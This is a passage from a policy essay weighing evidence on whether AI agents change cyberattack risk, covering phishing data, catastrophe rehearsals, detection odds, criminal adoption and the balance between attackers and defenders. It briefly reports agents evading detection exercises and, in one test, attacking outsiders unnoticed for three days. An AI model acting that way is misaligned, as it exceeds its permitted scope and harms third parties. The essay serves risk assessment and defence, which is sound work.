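The phishing figures do not prove that AI had little effect. The closure of the domain service during the same period could have hidden an increase. The number of attacks can also stay flat while each one becomes more effective, and CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written phishing emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt AI. Their case study rated the risk as moderate, but it concerned chat assistants that answer technical questions. An agent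 that carries out a whole intrusion removes many more obstacles. Their general argument still holds for agents, because a score on a cyber range does not show how many criminals will use the model.

### Thirty years of predicted catastrophe

In October 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The companies expected it within six to twelve months. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, sees an old pattern from American cyber policy, in which people treat disaster as inevitable, assume the public will panic, and predict that Washington will act only afterwards unless fear of the scenario prompts it to act sooner.

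The name comes from a 1983 television film about nuclear war that reached 100 million Americans. RAND turned "the day after" into a planning method in the early 1990s. In a 1996 study, it imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the United States and its allies in the Middle East. Many similar exercises followed, some in secret and some on live television. Thirty years after that study, the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson judges that cyberattacks have been Iran's least effective response so far.

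Lawson objects to companies using invented disasters to influence Congress and to journalists treating serious people's worry as evidence of the threat, but not to planning itself. That criticism applies much more to the rehearsals than to the tests, because the models could fail a test such as Zero Energy, and GPT-5.6 Sol did.

The record of failed predictions is still evidence about how often such catastrophes occur. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of a rare event. If the event has occurred in s of the past n years, its chance of occurring next year is (s + 1) / (n + 2). With no catastrophe in 30 years, that is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Counting 2017, the year of WannaCry and NotPetya, would raise it to about 6%. These are reasonable starting points for a sceptic. But the rule assumes that next year will resemble the past thirty, which people who expect a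 step change deny. They need strong evidence to move from 3% to "expected within a year", and so far they have much better evidence about models than about attackers.

### From simulated networks to defended ones

Zero Energy is the best evidence for a step change, but nobody defended the network during the tests. The NCSC expects that such attacks would be detectable, which is reassuring only for organisations that can respond in time.

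A faster attack can be more likely to succeed because defenders have less time to detect it. Suppose that a security team has a 10% chance of catching an intruder in any given hour. An intruder would then have only about a 1% chance of going uncaught for 42.6 hours, the median length of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs. The chance rises to about 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, and to about 57% for that model's fastest run, which took just over five hours. If detection instead depends on the number of suspicious actions, a model that performs the same actions faster gains less, although staff still have less time to react to each alert.

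The evidence is mixed on how easily defenders can detect attacks by AI. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only about half of its attempts at Irregular's evasion exercises, and the AI tools that criminals used in autumn 2026 were noisy. CSIS argues that every step in a long attack gives defenders another chance to notice it. But AISI's staff took three days to notice agents attacking outsiders during a test in July.

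An experiment could settle much of this. Testers could run the same model on the same network with and without a security team that does not know when the attack will come, and have skilled human attackers attempt the same attack. If the model still succeeded in most runs against an ordinary company's team, the range results would apply to defended networks too. If it almost never succeeded, the lack of defenders would explain much of its perfect record. The experiment would need more than the dozen runs AISI used, because even 12 failures in a row could not rule out a true success rate of 24%.

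### How quickly attackers adopt new tools

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's four adoption factors suggest that criminals will want AI agents. Agents are cheap, can attack many targets at once and need less expertise than manual hacking. They do worse on the fourth factor, avoiding defences, because current agents are easy to detect, but this will not deter criminals whose victims do not monitor their security alerts.

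Events in 2026 fit this picture, but the speed of adoption is unclear because the NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rise from September and gave no count. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* mentions that Google disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed with AI. That campaign shows that at least one attacker has started, but it does not contradict Sanabria's claim that the practice had not become normal.

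If Sanabria is right that criminals ignore zero-days because old flaws are enough, they will have a reason to switch once defenders fix the old flaws. The switch could come late and fairly suddenly, after a long period in which the sceptics looked right. The fact that exploitation had not risen by early November is therefore weak evidence against the Five Eyes warning, though it is also what we would expect if attackers have little use for the new capability.

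To distinguish between these explanations, investigators could track a fixed group of organisations and record how many intrusions used a zero-day, how old the other exploited flaws were and how many attacks showed signs of an AI agent. The NCSC's forecast for open-weight models provides a natural test. If a model that can regularly complete Zero Energy becomes free to download in 2027, and these measurements have barely changed a year later, a lack of capable models was not what held attackers back. A sharp rise within a few months of its release would support the warnings, especially if the attacks used techniques that earlier models could not manage.

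### Whether skill was the bottleneck

Something other than hacking may limit how many crimes a gang can commit. A ransomware gang might be able to break into 10 companies a month and negotiate with 12 victims. If AI lets it break into 50, it can still extort only 12, so its extortions rise by 20% while its hacking capacity rises fivefold. The gang could also use AI to negotiate, but it would run into another limit, such as laundering the money.

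A lack of skill does seem to limit intrusion. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, people with an AI agent reached the internal network much more often than people without one. Skill may matter even more for industrial sabotage. 吕 reports that US agencies have warned of attackers using AI-written scripts to prepare attacks on controllers common in water and power plants. These controllers have long had weaknesses, but hackers used to need a lot of time to understand how they worked. For phishing, by contrast, Lukošiūtė and Swanda's evidence suggests that writing skill was never the main limit. I think whether AI removes the skill bottleneck depends on the crime, so an overall claim either way is likely to be wrong for some crimes.

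Who the attackers are would be better evidence than how many attacks occur. If a lack of skill had kept people out, investigators should find more newcomers with little technical background carrying out entire intrusions, and more attacks on industrial systems by groups that previously managed only simple disruption. If CSIS is right, most of the growth should come from established, moderately skilled groups that attack more often. Leaked internal messages could also reveal which tasks take up most of a gang's time. In messages leaked from the ransomware group Black Basta, members discuss using ChatGPT to write phishing emails.

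### Whether defenders gain as much

In Martin's account, David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an automated tool can keep trying until it succeeds, while defensive work often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business that the defender is trying to protect. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows the work to human speed.

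Some argue that defenders can shape the balance because they can search their own code before anyone attacks it and decide how their networks are built. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, argues that AI could greatly improve defence by helping people harden systems and detect threats faster. "Attackers aren't omnipotent," the NCSC's Paul Chichester told defenders, according to Expert Insights. CSIS adds that defenders do not have to fix every flaw first. If they separate the parts of a network and limit what each account can do, a single flaw need not lead to a full takeover.

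Patching shows how the result depends on both attackers and defenders. Once a software maker releases a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw. An organisation is exposed from when attackers have a working exploit until it installs the fix. The times below are invented.

| Who speeds up | Attackers have an exploit after | Organisation installs the fix after | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
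| Nobody | 5 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| Attackers, tenfold | 12 hours | 10 days | 9.5 days |
| Both, tenfold | 12 hours | 1 day | 12 hours |

Exposure nearly doubles if only attackers speed up, but falls by 90% if defenders speed up equally. That fall supports the optimists, but only for flaws that already have a fix, and only if organisations can patch ten times faster.

Chismon's argument is strongest on that second condition. The NCSC wants internet-facing systems patched within hours, but a rushed patch can cause the outage he describes. The UK government met a similar obstacle in a pilot that used AI to look for flaws in departments' public code. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that people still had to prioritise each finding and review the repair. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, NCSC guidance warns that finding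 more flaws can make security worse if a team has no process for handling them.

His argument is weaker for work done before software reaches a live system. A developer can test a repair on a copy, where a mistake harms nobody, and if the exploit no longer works, that is a clear sign that the repair succeeded. Software makers may therefore benefit greatly from AI well before the companies that run their products, and the record number of patches in 2026 is consistent with this. Hospitals and water plants with old systems would be among the last to benefit.

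Chismon suggests that defenders start by using AI for low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports, and judge further automation by how far an action reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, and how predictable and reversible the result would be. The British government hopes to go much further with its planned Cyber Shield. Computer Weekly describes AI agents that would look for weaknesses and others that would defend against them, possibly without human intervention. Chismon acknowledges nobody has worked out how to make such autonomous actions safe enough. Access to the models is also uncertain. A RUSI commentary argues that the new tools will become necessary for basic defence, and raises the question of how Britain can use the best of them without becoming dependent on their makers.

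To see whether attackers or defenders are gaining on known flaws, researchers could compare how soon after a fix is released attackers typically first exploit the flaw with how long defenders typically take to install the fix. If the gap between the two times shrinks, defenders are keeping up. The experiment with a defended range could also compare a team without AI, a team with AI and a fully automated defence, counting both the intrusions each stopped and the outages it caused.

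### Forecasts that could be wrong

The argument would be easier to resolve if people on each side said in advance what would change their minds. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published with Harvard's Belfer Center, takes this approach to terrorism. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen.

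Writing the predictions down before an attack keeps anyone from changing the explanation afterwards to fit it. But predictions about how an attack will happen are hard to score until one occurs, so a year without attacks would be little evidence for or against them. They also concern terrorism, while most of the evidence on AI-enabled hacking concerns crime and espionage. They are more useful for settling which mistakes mattered than for judging how quickly the threat is growing.

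The forecast that Lawson criticises has a deadline of October 2027, and if no such attack has occurred by then, the companies that expected one will have been wrong about the date. But the published version does not specify how many people must lose power or banking, for how long, or how much AI must contribute, so both sides could claim that a medium-sized outage supported their view.

Horne's "unprecedented rise" could be tested if it had a number and a date. Suppose people who expect a step change give a 70% chance that serious incidents in Britain will double by the end of 2027, while people who expect gradual change give 15%. A reader who initially thought the two views equally likely should become about 82% confident in the step change if incidents double, and about 26% confident if they don't. The forecasters would also have to agree on who counts the incidents and what makes one serious,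 since the total could double just because more victims reported attacks.
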